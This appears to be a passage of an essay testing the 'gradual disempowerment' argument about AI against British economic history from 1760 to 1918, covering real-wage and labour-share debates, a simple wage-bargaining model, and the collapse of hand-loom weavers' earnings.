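# Whether ordinary people lose influence over AI when their labour loses value: the evidence from industrial Britain

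## The argument that people have influence because their work is needed

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them step by step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea at length. Most earlier writing about catastrophic risk from AI dealt with people who misuse it, or with AI systems that seize power against their makers' wishes. This scenario requires neither. Even if every AI system does what its operator asks, ordinary people may end up with little say because firms and governments no longer need them for much.

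The forecast rests on a claim about the past, that states and employers have served ordinary people largely because they needed their work. The worry about machines is much older than AI. The economist David Ricardo wrote in a private letter of 1821 that if machinery could do all the work there would be "no demand for labor" (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*). At the time, power looms were starting to ruin the hand-loom weavers of northern England. Over the following century, Britain's working population went from having almost no votes to having most of them. The country's history from about 1760 to 1918 is therefore evidence about how machines affect the value of work and how that value affects people's influence.

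### The premises

Kulveit and colleagues build their case on six claims. In slightly plainer words they are:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, broadly produce what people want, although nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate human acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
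3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so failure in one can spread. A firm with more economic power can, for example, buy more influence over regulation.
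6. If the drift goes far enough in several systems at once, humans lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, possibly including the resources they need to stay alive.

The last three claims concern how far the loss would go. Claims 2 and 3 introduce the dependence on work, and they are the ones that historical evidence can support or undermine.

Kulveit and colleagues call influence *explicit* when people act in order to change something, as when they vote, strike, boycott a company, buy from firms whose conduct they approve of, or refuse to work in an industry. *Implicit* influence requires no such intention. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive. A government that recruits its soldiers and police from the population has to treat that population carefully, since the soldiers may refuse orders or stand aside while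 somebody else overthrows the government. Human officials and judges apply the law with some discretion. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence may matter more than explicit influence, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Their distinction does not separate the channels of influence that depend on valuable labour from those that don't. Strikes and votes are both explicit, but a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, while an unemployed person's ballot counts for as much as an engineer's. Even so, Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections might survive in form but lose much of their meaning, because a state that no longer needed its citizens' taxes or cooperation would have less to lose by ignoring them. A forum essay, *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, goes further and claims that strikes, boycotts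 and votes all depend on human labour being scarce enough to matter, which would mean that the vote gives no independent protection.

People can also lose influence while staying well off or even growing richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs. Redistribution might secure people's income but worsen their loss of influence, because the state gains leverage over citizens who live on its payments and no longer fund it through taxes.

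Critics have mostly attacked the later claims. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply on the same forums, accepts that states would lose an incentive to serve citizens whose labour had no economic value. But it argues that the people who run the leading states and AI companies would keep their power as long as the AI obeyed them, so humanity as a whole would not be disempowered. That may well be correct, but everyone else could still lose influence. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that capable AI advisers might help people notice this loss of influence and correct it. The profile also says that the likelihood of any of these scenarios is very uncertain.

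### Two claims about the past

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years "because they've needed us". He argued that freedom, private property and self-determination proved the most effective way to produce economic growth, and that states that failed to grow fell behind their competitors. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that liberal democracy made countries stronger in war as well as richer, and Duvenaud agreed. On this argument, once machines can do the work, sharing power would no longer give states a competitive advantage, and might put them at a disadvantage.

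Duvenaud's dates for when people began to be "treated well" are hard to square with British history. Two or three hundred years before the interview was between about the 1720s and the 1820s, and fewer than one in ten men in Britain could vote before 1832. Acemoglu and Johnson add that the government actively prevented workers from bargaining together. Either "treated well" means something much less than political rights, such as secure property, or the good treatment began later than Duvenaud suggests.

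His claim also combines two reasons for a state to behave well: people can threaten to withhold work that rulers need, and freedom produces growth, which gives rulers a reason to grant it even without a threat. But his own forecast includes a form of influence that does not depend on work. He expects that many jobless citizens, living on a state income, would become something like full-time activists, and that governments would find them disruptive enough to want to restrict them. They could keep causing trouble at least until the state had the means to stop them, which Kulveit and colleagues think AI surveillance and policing might supply.

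*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they affect who stays in power, through votes or credible threats. The paper compares AI to oil. Countries with abundant natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". A rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue, depends little on taxing its citizens' work, so it gains much less from building schools than a government that taxes wages. If AI did most work, the paper argues, every government and many firms would have the incentives of a rentier state.

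Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be worse, because oil can run out and still takes people to extract it and administer the proceeds, while AI keeps improving and could replace soldiers and officials too. They also answer the objection that some jobs will always go to humans. They reply that parents may well keep wanting human teachers, but governments would no longer have an economic reason to fund the schools. Not all oil states fit the pattern, and Drago and Laine discuss Norway and Oman as exceptions.

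In an earlier essay of the same title, Drago quoted Laine's view that the interests of states and people have been "unusually aligned" since the industrial revolution. Laine contrasted this with feudalism, under which a ruler did best by building an upper class to extract rents from illiterate peasants. Laine's view is close to Duvenaud's claim and covers a similar period. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole, and worries that this leverage is already starting to disappear.

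### Three links that can fail separately

To get from work to influence over a technology, the argument has to pass through three links:

- Valuable labour gives people bargaining power, which is the ability to get better terms from an employer or ruler by threatening to withhold something they need.
- Bargaining power gives them political voice, which is the ability to affect what government does, through votes, petitions, parties, protest or office.
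- One or both of these let them steer technology: they affect which machines people invent, whether anyone adopts them, or the terms of their use.

The argument is weakened if a group did valuable work but had no influence, because being needed is then at best part of the explanation for good treatment. A group that kept or gained influence after its work lost its value would be stronger counter-evidence, since it would show that valuable work is not necessary for influence. The forecast assumes that influence disappears when the need for work does, and even a long list of cases in which needed workers did well cannot establish this assumption.

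Slavery is an exception to the link between valuable labour and bargaining power. Britain's cotton mills ran increasingly on American cotton, a crop that grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million pounds in 1821, and enslaved people did much of the work of growing it. Their labour was worth a great deal to the people who held them, but it gave them hardly any bargaining power because they could not leave or openly refuse to work. Valuable labour can therefore give workers bargaining power only where they can withhold it. In Britain, the evidence to look for is cases where workers were in demand but the law kept them from organising, and cases where workers in a ruined trade still won better terms.

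Scholars disagree about the link between bargaining power and political voice. The sociologist Adaner Usmani argues, in an essay on the history website Bunk, that the poor win democracy when economic change lets them disrupt the routines on which elites depend for their wealth. He rejects the rival explanations that growing wealth or the threat of rebellion brings democracy. *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2019), a summary of his cross-country research in Marxist Sociology, reports that the quality of democracy rises with the share of working-age people in certain industries, and that a strong landlord class obstructs it. If Usmani is right, machines that made workers unnecessary would remove the main thing that won them the vote. If the threat of rebellion won it instead, the loss of influence is less certain, because people can threaten to rebel even when their work isn't needed.

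British evidence against this argument would include cases where groups gained the vote although they could not disrupt production, cases where workers were long denied it although employers badly needed them, and signs that politicians extended the vote for their own reasons, such as party advantage. Rulers have also historically needed soldiers who would obey orders and officials who would carry them out without delay, so a man whose trade had collapsed could still be wanted as a soldier. *Extreme power concentration*, another forum essay, treats this need for obedience separately from economic leverage.

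As for steering technology, the link would look weak if machines spread at the same speed and on the same terms whether workers were strong or weak. Workers' strength could also work against them, because pushing up their own wages gives employers a better reason to buy machines. They would then affect technology, but not in the direction they wanted.

### Bargaining power as a sum

A small model makes the first link more exact. Let the wage be

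w = b + s(v − b)

Here b is what the worker could get elsewhere, and v is what the employer gains by having this worker. The surplus the two can share is v − b, and s is the worker's share of it, between 0 and 1. Economists use this rule widely. In *Unemployment Volatility* (2024), for instance, the worker's gain from taking a job over staying unemployed equals a fixed share of the surplus the job creates.

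If no machine can do a worker's job, v is what the work is worth. If a machine can do it, an employer who loses the worker can keep the output by buying the machine, so v is the worth of the work or the cost of the machine, whichever is lower.

If b = 10, s = 0.5 and the work is worth 30, the surplus is 20. The worker gets half of it, so the wage is 10 + 10 = 20. If a machine becomes available that does the same work for 14, the surplus shrinks to 4 and the wage falls to 10 + 2 = 12. The work is still worth 30 to the employer and the worker is no less skilled, but the employer now loses less if the worker leaves. Before the machine, the employer would have lost 30 of output and saved 20 in wages, a net loss of 10. Afterwards, the employer would pay 14 for the machine instead of 12 for the worker, a net loss of 2.

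| Situation | b | s | v | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine can do the job | 10 | 0.5 | 30 | 20 |
| A machine costs 14 | 10 | 0.5 | 14 | 12 |
| A machine costs 14, and a union raises the workers' share | 10 | 0.8 | 14 | 13.2 |
| A machine costs 14, and other jobs pay less too | 4 | 0.5 | 14 | 9 |
| A machine costs 8 | 10 | 0.5 | 8 | No deal; the worker leaves for 10 elsewhere |

At a wage of 12 the employer never buys the machine, but the option of buying it still holds the wage down. Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, built a model of the business cycle in which firms can automate, and argue that the threat of doing so weakens workers in wage negotiations. That is mainly a theoretical result, though they find it consistent with the data. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, used American survey data and an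 index of how easily machines could do each job, and found that the threat lowers wages even where no firm has adopted the technology. The effect was larger where unions were stronger, and the wage calculation gives the same result. With s = 0.8 and no machine the wage would have been 26, so the machine lowers the unionised worker's wage by 12.8 and the other worker's by only 8. Stronger unions win higher wages when there is no machine, but no union can push the wage above 14 without making the machine the cheaper choice.

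The model also shows why a falling wage alone does not prove that labour has lost value, in the sense that employers will pay less for human work because something else does it more cheaply. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that technologies that make workers easier to monitor can shift gains from workers to firms, and that employers who can coerce workers may pay them less even as productivity rises. In the model, these changes act on s and b. A ban on unions, for example, lowers s without changing what the work is worth. Interpreting British wage figures therefore requires knowing which of the three numbers changed.

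For AI, the most important variable may be b, the worker's other options. A machine that replaces a single trade leaves these roughly intact and can even improve them. When machines took over cotton spinning, cheap yarn created so much work for weavers that many former spinners became weavers themselves. If machines could do nearly everything, b would fall for almost everyone at the same time.

### Britain from 1760 to 1918 as a test

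The economic dates below, up to about 1850, follow Acemoglu and Johnson. Most of the rest are Acts of Parliament.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| From 1760 | Inventors mechanise cotton spinning. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by around 1795. |
| About 1780–1800 | Cheap yarn brings hand-loom weavers a boom. |
| 1799–1800 | The Combination Acts ban workers from organising to raise wages. |
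| 1811–1816 | The Luddites break machines in the Midlands and the north. |
| 1813–1833 | The number of power looms grows from about 2,400 to at least 100,000. |
| 1819 | In Manchester, troops attack a crowd of perhaps 60,000 calling for political reform (the Peterloo Massacre). |
| 1824 | Parliament repeals the Combination Acts, then restores some limits a year later. |
| 1832 | The first Reform Act extends the vote, mostly to middle-class men. |
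| 1833 | A Factory Act limits children's hours in textile mills and creates inspectors. |
| 1830s–1850s | Railways and other industries start to create new kinds of work, which become widespread after about 1850. Workers share more widely in the gains from then on. |
| 1867, 1884 | Two further Reform Acts give the vote to many working men, first in the towns and then in the countryside. |
| 1918 | Nearly all men over 21 gain the vote, and so do women over 30 who meet a property qualification. |

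The British record is a fair test of Duvenaud's and Laine's claims, since both rest them on roughly this period. Machinery reached different trades at different times, which allows comparisons between workers who lived under the same laws. People thrown out of spinning soon found other work, while the weavers a generation later mostly did not. Voting rights and labour laws also changed in steps with known dates. Acemoglu and Johnson already draw lessons for AI from these decades, concluding that workers share in the gains from machines only when the technology raises the demand for labour and workers have enough power to claim a part. The documents are plentiful because parliamentary committees investigated weaving repeatedly, but the weavers' testimony needs some caution, since they were petitioning for help and had a motive to exaggerate their hardship.

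The main objection is that British labour as a whole never became unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues list weaving among the narrow tasks that earlier machines took over, and they argue that AI differs because it may compete with people across nearly all mental work. The British state still needed human taxpayers, soldiers and clerks throughout, so people never lost their implicit influence. Much else changed during the same 160 years, including wars, the growth of cities and the example of other countries, so one country's history is not enough to separate the causes cleanly. Usmani, for example, found some evidence that having democratic neighbours makes democracy more likely.

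Britain's experience can therefore support the argument more strongly than it can count against it. If a group such as the weavers lost its influence along with its trade, in a country that still needed most people's work, a whole population in that position would probably do no better. If the weavers kept some influence, the reason might be that other workers, still in demand, supported them, and this would be weak evidence about a world with no such workers. Even evidence that the weavers lost influence should be applied cautiously to today's democracies, because most weavers had no vote to begin with, whereas people today would already have the vote when they lost their work.

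## Did labour lose value in Britain's industrial revolution?

Historians have argued since the 1840s over whether British workers gained anything from the first decades of machinery. Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, wrote in 1845 that industrialists "grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners". In this "standard-of-living debate", pessimists hold that real wages barely rose before about 1840, and optimists that they rose a good deal.

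The real wage is the money wage divided by the price of what workers buy, so it measures how much workers could afford. It does not alone show whether labour lost value, because real wages can stagnate while employers want workers as much as ever, for instance if food prices rise.

### How much wages rose

Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) contains the best-known pessimistic estimate. Feinstein built an index of manual workers' average earnings from 1770 onwards and divided it by his own cost-of-living index. After allowing for unemployment and the number of dependants, he concluded that the standard of living of the average working-class family rose by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

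Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared Feinstein's wage series with estimates of national output. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 percent and the real wage by only 12 percent. Allen named this period after Engels. Over the next 60 years the real wage grew faster, rising 123 percent while output per worker rose 90 percent. The 12 percent figure uses Feinstein's own price index. A revised index, which Allen used for much of the paper, gives a gain of 18 percent between 1780 and 1840.

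The economic historian Gregory Clark is the leading optimist. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005), he used building workers' wages over eight centuries and found no trend in real wages before 1800. In his 2010 series, real wages rise by 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840. He has also argued that national output grew more slowly than most historians believe, which would make workers the main winners from industrialisation.

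Allen attributes Clark's higher wage growth to a new consumer price index. He accepts some of its components as improvements on Feinstein's and rejects others, and an index that combines the better components of each is much closer to Feinstein's. He also objects to Clark's output figures, which rely on rents from new leases. During the inflation of the Napoleonic Wars, new leases cost more than existing ones, so Clark's method would overstate national income in 1801 and understate its growth afterwards. Even with Clark's wages, Allen finds a pause, though a milder one.

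Most of these series rely on daily wages, but historians often don't know how many days a man worked, and many assume 250 a year. Humphries and Weisdorf avoided this problem in *Unreal wages?* (2018) by collecting 6,800 payments from 1260 to 1850 to men whom English employers hired by the year. Many of these men also received board and lodging, which Humphries and Weisdorf valued at the cost of Allen's standard basket of goods. The basket contained 2,500 calories of food and drink a day and some clothing, fuel and rent. Measured in the same baskets, an unskilled man's total yearly income rose 31 percent, from 2.89 baskets in the 1780s to 3.79 in the 1830s.

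Men got only part of that gain from better pay, and the rest from a longer working year. Earnings from 250 days' work at the day wage rose by only 19 percent over the same period, measured in the same baskets. On these figures, a day labourer would have had to work about 305 days in the 1780s to earn as much as a man on a yearly contract, and about 338 days in the 1830s. Humphries and Weisdorf think that working people probably had to work longer years to get their gains.

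The evidence is also thin for the period that matters most, after 1800, which accounts for only 223 of the 6,800 payments. Because the method counts everyone's board as exactly one basket, it cannot show changes in how well employers fed their workers.

| Estimate | Whose pay | Prices | Period | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | Manual workers, adjusted for unemployment and dependants | His own cost-of-living index | 1780s–1850s | Under 15% |
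| Feinstein's wage index, as Allen reports it | Manual workers | Feinstein's index | 1780–1840 | 12% |
| Allen | Manual workers, from Feinstein | Allen's revised index | 1780–1840 | 18% |
| Clark's 2010 series | Average wage | Clark's new consumer price index | 1780–1840 | 46.5% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | Unskilled men hired by the year | Cost of Allen's basket | 1780s–1830s | 31% |

These figures don't measure living conditions in the towns where industry was hiring. Manchester grew from 75,000 people in 1801 to 351,000 in 1871. According to slides in the Bank of England's *how does technological progress impact work*, life expectancy at birth in the 1810s was 32.5 years in large towns and 43.3 in the countryside. By the 1860s it was still only 33.0 in large towns. A family that moved to a mill town for higher wages could easily have ended up worse off.

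Much of the spread between 12 and 46.5 percent comes from the choice of price index. By most of these estimates, workers' purchasing power still rose more slowly than output per worker. The question is whether this happened because employers needed workers less.

### The price of bread and the price of cloth

The labour share, the part of national income that people receive for their work, is the most direct check. Let w be the money wage, L the number of workers, p the price of what the country produces and Y its output. Then

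labour share = (w × L) / (p × Y) = (w/p) / (Y/L)

The labour share therefore falls when w/p grows more slowly than output per worker. Allen's headline figures give 1.12/1.46 = 0.77, a fall of almost a quarter, which would have reduced a labour share of 60 percent to 46 percent. That would be strong evidence that machines were replacing workers, or at least that employers were keeping nearly all the gains.

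The calculation is valid only if wages and output are measured in the same prices, and here they are not. Allen's wage series divides money wages by the price of what workers bought, but for this calculation they should be divided by the price of what workers produced, which gives the product wage.

Suppose a mill worker makes 10 yards of cloth a day, which sell for 2 pence a yard, and earns 12 pence. Ignoring the cost of materials, the worker gets 60 percent of the 20 pence of revenue. A loaf costs 4 pence, so the wage buys 3 loaves. A better machine then raises output to 15 yards, the price of cloth falls to 1.6 pence a yard, and revenue rises to 24 pence. The wage rises to 14.4 pence, which is still 60 percent of revenue. If a loaf now costs 4.8 pence, the wage still buys only 3 loaves.

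The wage buys no more loaves than before, but it buys 9 yards of cloth instead of 6, an increase exactly in proportion to output. The employer still pays the worker the same fraction of revenue, and the gain went to people who buy cloth and people who sell bread. Comparing the wage in loaves with output in yards would wrongly suggest that the employer had kept all of it.

Nicholas Crafts argues in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020; journal version 2022) that something like this happened in Britain. He kept Feinstein's money wages, so he did not have to settle the argument with Clark. He divided them by the average price of everything Britain produced, using annual figures that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015. Britain exported large amounts of cotton cloth and other manufactures whose prices were falling fast. On one index, the price of its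 exports relative to its imports fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840. Crafts's series imply that the price of what workers bought rose about 19 percent between 1780 and 1840 relative to the price of what the country produced.

Crafts also found a mistake in the output figure. Allen reported that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, but his own method should have given 39 percent. The newer data give 38 percent. Each change affects the implied labour share as follows.

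| Comparison, 1780–1840 | Wage | Output per worker | Implied change in labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen's headline figures | +12% | +46% | −23% |
| Allen's revised price index and corrected output | +18% | +39% | −15% |
| Crafts's product wage and the newer output data | +44% | +38% | +4% |

The corrections to the old figures remove about a third of the apparent fall, and the switch to the product wage removes the rest.

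Allen had anticipated part of this objection in 2009. He divided total money wages by the money value of national output, which requires no price index, and found on the figures then available that labour's share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. He concluded that changes in relative prices could not explain the whole shift. Crafts used the same money wages, so most of the remaining disagreement must come from the money value of national output in each year, for which Allen did not yet have Broadberry's annual series. Even on the older figures, labour's share fell by a tenth of its 1801 level, well short of a quarter.

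Other estimates mostly side with Crafts. The labour shares below are percentages of national income.

| Series | 1770 | 1800 | 1840 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 56.5 | 55.8 | 49.0 | 44.4 |
| Crafts | 61.0 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| Clark's 2010 series | 58.4 | 57.7 | 64.5 | 65.1 |

Crafts took his figure for labour's share in 1800 from Allen, so only the changes before and after that year are his own estimates. Allen later made a separate estimate from social tables, which are lists from the period giving the size and income of each social class. It put labour's share at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846. Allen's 2009 series now looks like the outlier.

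Crafts thinks any pause in labour's share of national income came in the late eighteenth century, when the share fell from 61.0 to 55.8 percent, and that it was shorter and shallower than economists have believed. The share going to profits rose from 17.2 percent in 1770 to 31.3 percent in 1860, while the share going to land rents fell from 21.8 to 8.5 percent. On this reading, industrialists gained mainly at the expense of landowners.

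Two longer series also show labour's share rising at some point during industrialisation. Humphries and Weisdorf find that it fell from over 80 percent in the late sixteenth century to under 60 percent in the early decades of industry, then recovered to 65 percent by about 1850. Kushnarev (2026) finds that it rose by more than 25 percentage points between 1750 and 2016, to 75 percent. *Labour market concentration since the British industrial revolution*, the source of that estimate, is a master's dissertation that the London School of Economics issued as a working paper.

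Kushnarev's series deserves less weight for this period. It implies a labour share of about 50 percent in 1750, while the other estimates for 1759 to 1770 lie between 56 and 61 percent. It also relies on Humphries and Weisdorf's income data, so it does not independently confirm their result. The series falls sharply between 1845 and 1865, but some of that fall may come from joining two sources, since their data end around then and the series switches to a different set of national accounts. Still, the series does not support the idea that industrialisation permanently reduced labour's share.

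### Why Allen expected wages to catch up

Allen's explanation of the pause in wage growth is useful even if the pause was smaller than he thought, because it also explains why such pauses end. Other historians had blamed bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which imposed tariffs that kept grain expensive until 1846. Allen wanted to see whether technology and investment alone could produce the pause.

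In his model, national output depends on land, capital and the workforce, and better technology acts like extra workers. Capital grows through investment and wears out at 2.4 percent a year. Workers save nothing, which fits the household budgets that survive from the period. All investment therefore comes out of profits and rents. Allen estimated that capitalists saved 19.6 percent of their profits and landlords 13.8 percent of their rents, so the fraction of national income that the country saves is

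saving rate = 0.196 × (profit share) + 0.138 × (rent share)

The formula gives a saving rate of 7.5 percent for the 1780s, when Allen's shares are 23.3 percent for profits and 21.4 percent for rents. It gives 9.3 percent for the 1840s, when profits had risen to 38.5 percent and rents had fallen to 12.5 percent. More profit meant more investment, even though each capitalist saved the same proportion as before. Actual investment rose somewhat faster, from about 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s and 1840s.

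The other important number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers could substitute capital for workers. Allen put it at about 0.2 for 1810, meaning that if wages rose by 10 percent relative to the cost of capital, employers would use only about 2 percent more capital per worker. Workers and capital were mostly useful together, because much of the investment went into housing and infrastructure, which a growing urban workforce needed in more or less fixed amounts, and because in most trades there was no machine to buy.

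The model then runs as follows:

1. After 1800, technology improves faster. In effect the country has many more workers, but not enough capital to equip them.
2. Capital is scarce, so its owners earn more. The profit rate doubles, from about 10 percent to over 20 percent, while wages stand still.
3. Capitalists invest part of their larger profits, and the capital stock grows faster.
4. By the middle of the century there is enough capital to match the technology. From then on, further improvements raise wages along with output.

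Allen tested the mechanism by changing its inputs. With productivity growth held at its pre-industrial rate, neither output nor inequality changed much. With no population growth, wages rose almost in step with output and the pause in wage growth disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip an expanding workforce. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when real wages rose strongly, so population growth cannot have been the whole cause of the pause.

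Allen's model reproduces the timing of the pause well, without being given the division of income for the years between 1770 and 1860. But Allen assumed that labour's share fell from 68 percent in 1770 to 58 percent in 1860, so the model tests only the path of the fall between those dates. If Crafts is right that labour's share hardly fell, the mechanism has much less to explain. The Corn Laws and the harvests would then deserve more attention again, since the remaining gap is between the prices workers paid and the prices employers received.

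### Slow growth and many more people

Another explanation for the poor wage record, from Crafts, is that there was little growth to share out. Output per worker rose by only 15.9 percent in the 50 years after 1770, and real wages rose by 11.6 percent. The usual measure of technical progress is total factor productivity, the growth in output that remains after accounting for extra labour, capital and land. Crafts estimates it at 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year before 1830 and about 0.6 percent over the next 30 years.

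These figures are low because the famous inventions of the period affected only part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4 percent of the workforce. Agriculture and most services other than transport had changed little. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Its largest contribution, about 0.4 points a year, came between 1850 and 1870.

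Meanwhile, population growth rose from about 0.36 percent a year before 1770 to 1.13 percent over the next 50 years. In earlier centuries population growth had reliably lowered wages. Crafts estimates that on the old pattern this growth would have cut real wages by about 25 percent by 1820, but they rose. In *The Race Between Population and Technology*, Crafts and Mills estimate that the English economy could absorb population growth of 0.4 percent a year without wages falling before 1760, and 1.5 percent afterwards. They attribute slow wage growth mostly to the surge in population.

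Britain's economy became much better at employing additional people during the decades when its most famous labour-saving machines appeared. This is hard to explain if machines were making workers dispensable.

### Whether employers still needed workers

Employment figures also suggest that labour did not lose value. Crafts estimates that labour input grew by 0.9 percent a year from 1770 to 1800 and by 1.3 percent a year from 1800 to 1860, making it about 2.8 times as large in 1860 as in 1770. The product wage, which is the cost of employing a worker relative to the price of the goods, rose by 67 percent over the same period. Population growth alone could have increased labour input, but it would have pushed the price of labour down. Since both rose, employers must have wanted more labour.

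The evidence that labour kept its value is weaker for the last decades of the eighteenth century. The product wage dipped by about 3 percent after 1770 and was only 4 percent above its starting level by 1800. But employers took on nearly a third more labour over the same period.

Growth also created new kinds of work. Between 1798 and 1846 the lower middle class grew from 253,000 families to 649,000, or from 8.6 to 15.4 percent of all families, while the working class stayed at about 61 percent. Some workers still suffered terrible losses, above all the hand-loom weavers, whose earnings collapsed even as the national averages improved.

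In the bargaining model, a general loss of value would mean a fall in v, the employer's gain from having the worker. The national record shows no sign of such a fall, or of employers as a group taking a growing share of what workers produced after 1800. If Humphries and Weisdorf are right about the working year, though, workers were putting in more days for their share. Workers had low wages and few rights even as employers wanted more and more of them, so demand for their labour was evidently not enough to make them prosperous, at least not quickly.

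These figures support the objection that British labour as a whole never became unnecessary. Working men won the vote while demand for their labour was rising, so the national record cannot show whether they would have kept their influence if demand had fallen.

Engels' pause is therefore a poor precedent for either side of the debate about AI. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Carl Benedikt Frey took Allen's figures as a warning of what AI might do to wages. Crafts replies that industrial Britain is not a case of machines sharply cutting labour's share. That seems right, but the British experience is still not reassuring, because the recovery in Allen's model happens only if capital needs workers. Mills and railways needed people to run them, so investment eventually raised wages.

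If AI could do most of the work, the elasticity of substitution would be high instead of low, and extra investment would buy more AI rather than create a need for more workers. The cost of the AI would then cap wages, as in the bargaining model, and that cost would probably be falling. A better historical comparison is with the trades where a machine took over the work and workers had to compete with its price.

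## What hand-loom weavers could do after their work lost its value

Hand-loom weavers are the closest British case of a large group whose labour did lose its value. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) estimates that one British man in ten was weaving cotton in the early nineteenth century. Most worked at home for a merchant who supplied the yarn, collected the finished cloth and paid by the piece.

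### Boom and collapse

Cheap machine-spun yarn set off a boom in weaving around 1780, and in the best years of the boom weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, describes farm labourers leaving farm work to become weavers, so that farmers had to raise wages to get the workers they needed.

Acemoglu and Johnson's figures, taken mostly from the statistician G. H. Wood, show the collapse that followed. Earnings are in old pence (12 to the shilling).

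| Year | Weaver's weekly earnings | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240 | 184,000 | Very few |
| 1813 | – | 212,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 99 | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| 1830 | 75 | About 240,000 | – |
| 1833 | – | 213,000 | At least 100,000 |
| 1850 | – | 40,000 | – |

Cotton factory workers earned a little over 120 pence a week in both 1806 and 1820, so weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning a fifth less. A parliamentary committee later calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly pay would buy. The average across the four fell from 281 pounds of food around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820. By the 1830s, weavers reportedly worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

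### Why earnings fell before the power loom spread

By 1820, power looms had taken over too little work to explain much of the almost 60 percent fall in hand-loom weavers' earnings. On Allen's figures, a power loom then ran at about the speed of a good hand-loom weaver. But mills ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, while Allen assumes that a weaver at home did nine and a half hours of actual work a day, five days a week. If the mills ran six days a week, each power loom did the work of 1.5 to 1.8 weavers. The 14,150 power looms of 1820 could therefore replace at most about 25,000 people, roughly a tenth of the trade.

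Overcrowding caused much of the fall in weavers' pay. Weaving was easy to learn and a loom cost little, so the boom attracted far more people than the trade could support once conditions worsened. War interrupted exports, and German manufacturers wove English yarn that might otherwise have gone to English weavers, as Cunningham notes. Trade slumped when the war ended. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and less than 27 in 1816. Cunningham thought that weavers' low pay delayed the power loom because it made hand-woven cloth cheap.

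Allen's costings give Cunningham some support. The first commercial power looms were slow, and they barely covered their costs even though hand-loom weavers were so well paid. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned no more than a building labourer, a power loom would have needed about 64 passes of the shuttle a minute to cover its costs, a speed that looms reached only around 1822. Yet in 1820 weavers were earning 99 pence a week, less than a building labourer earned in four days at 27 to 30 pence a day. Their pay had already fallen well below the level to which competition from the power loom should have pushed it. The calculation is rough because it uses the prices of 1800 to 1814, but it suggests that until about 1820 weavers' pay fell mainly because they were undercutting one another.

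The power loom made the fall in hand-loom weavers' pay permanent. By 1836 its shuttle made about 100 passes a minute, and one worker could mind two looms. If overcrowding had been the only problem, pay should have recovered as weavers left the trade, but mills could now supply the cloth instead.

Weavers were also slow to leave the trade. Their numbers stayed near 240,000 until 1831, partly because many disliked factory discipline. In *The Condition of England and the Standard of Living*, the economic historian John Brown finds that power-loom weavers needed substantial extra pay to make up for high rents and poor sanitation in the mill towns. Hand-loom weavers who moved to a factory therefore gained less than the difference in wages.

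Many weavers could not have moved to other work anyway. Factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, and they preferred women and children, whom they could pay less. John Maxwell, the MP for Lanarkshire and the weavers' most persistent advocate, told Parliament that unions in other trades turned weavers away because they feared weavers would lower everyone's pay. Another MP, Charles Hindley, complained in 1837 that weavers applied for mill jobs without success while government agents arranged mill contracts for farm labourers. In the bargaining model, the value of the worker's other options (b) had fallen along with the employer's gain from the work (v).

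### Petitions, strikes and Peterloo, 1808–1819

In 1808 the cotton weavers asked Parliament for a legal minimum price for their work. George Rose, a minister, proposed the bill on 19 May but said he was acting on the weavers' wishes, not because he believed in the principle. According to Hansard, the official report of parliamentary debates, he also said the employers consented. Sir Robert Peel, himself a cotton manufacturer, doubted that many did. Another MP argued that high wages had once drawn too many people into weaving and that a minimum would draw in more. Nobody in the debate blamed machines. Rose withdrew the proposal the same day.

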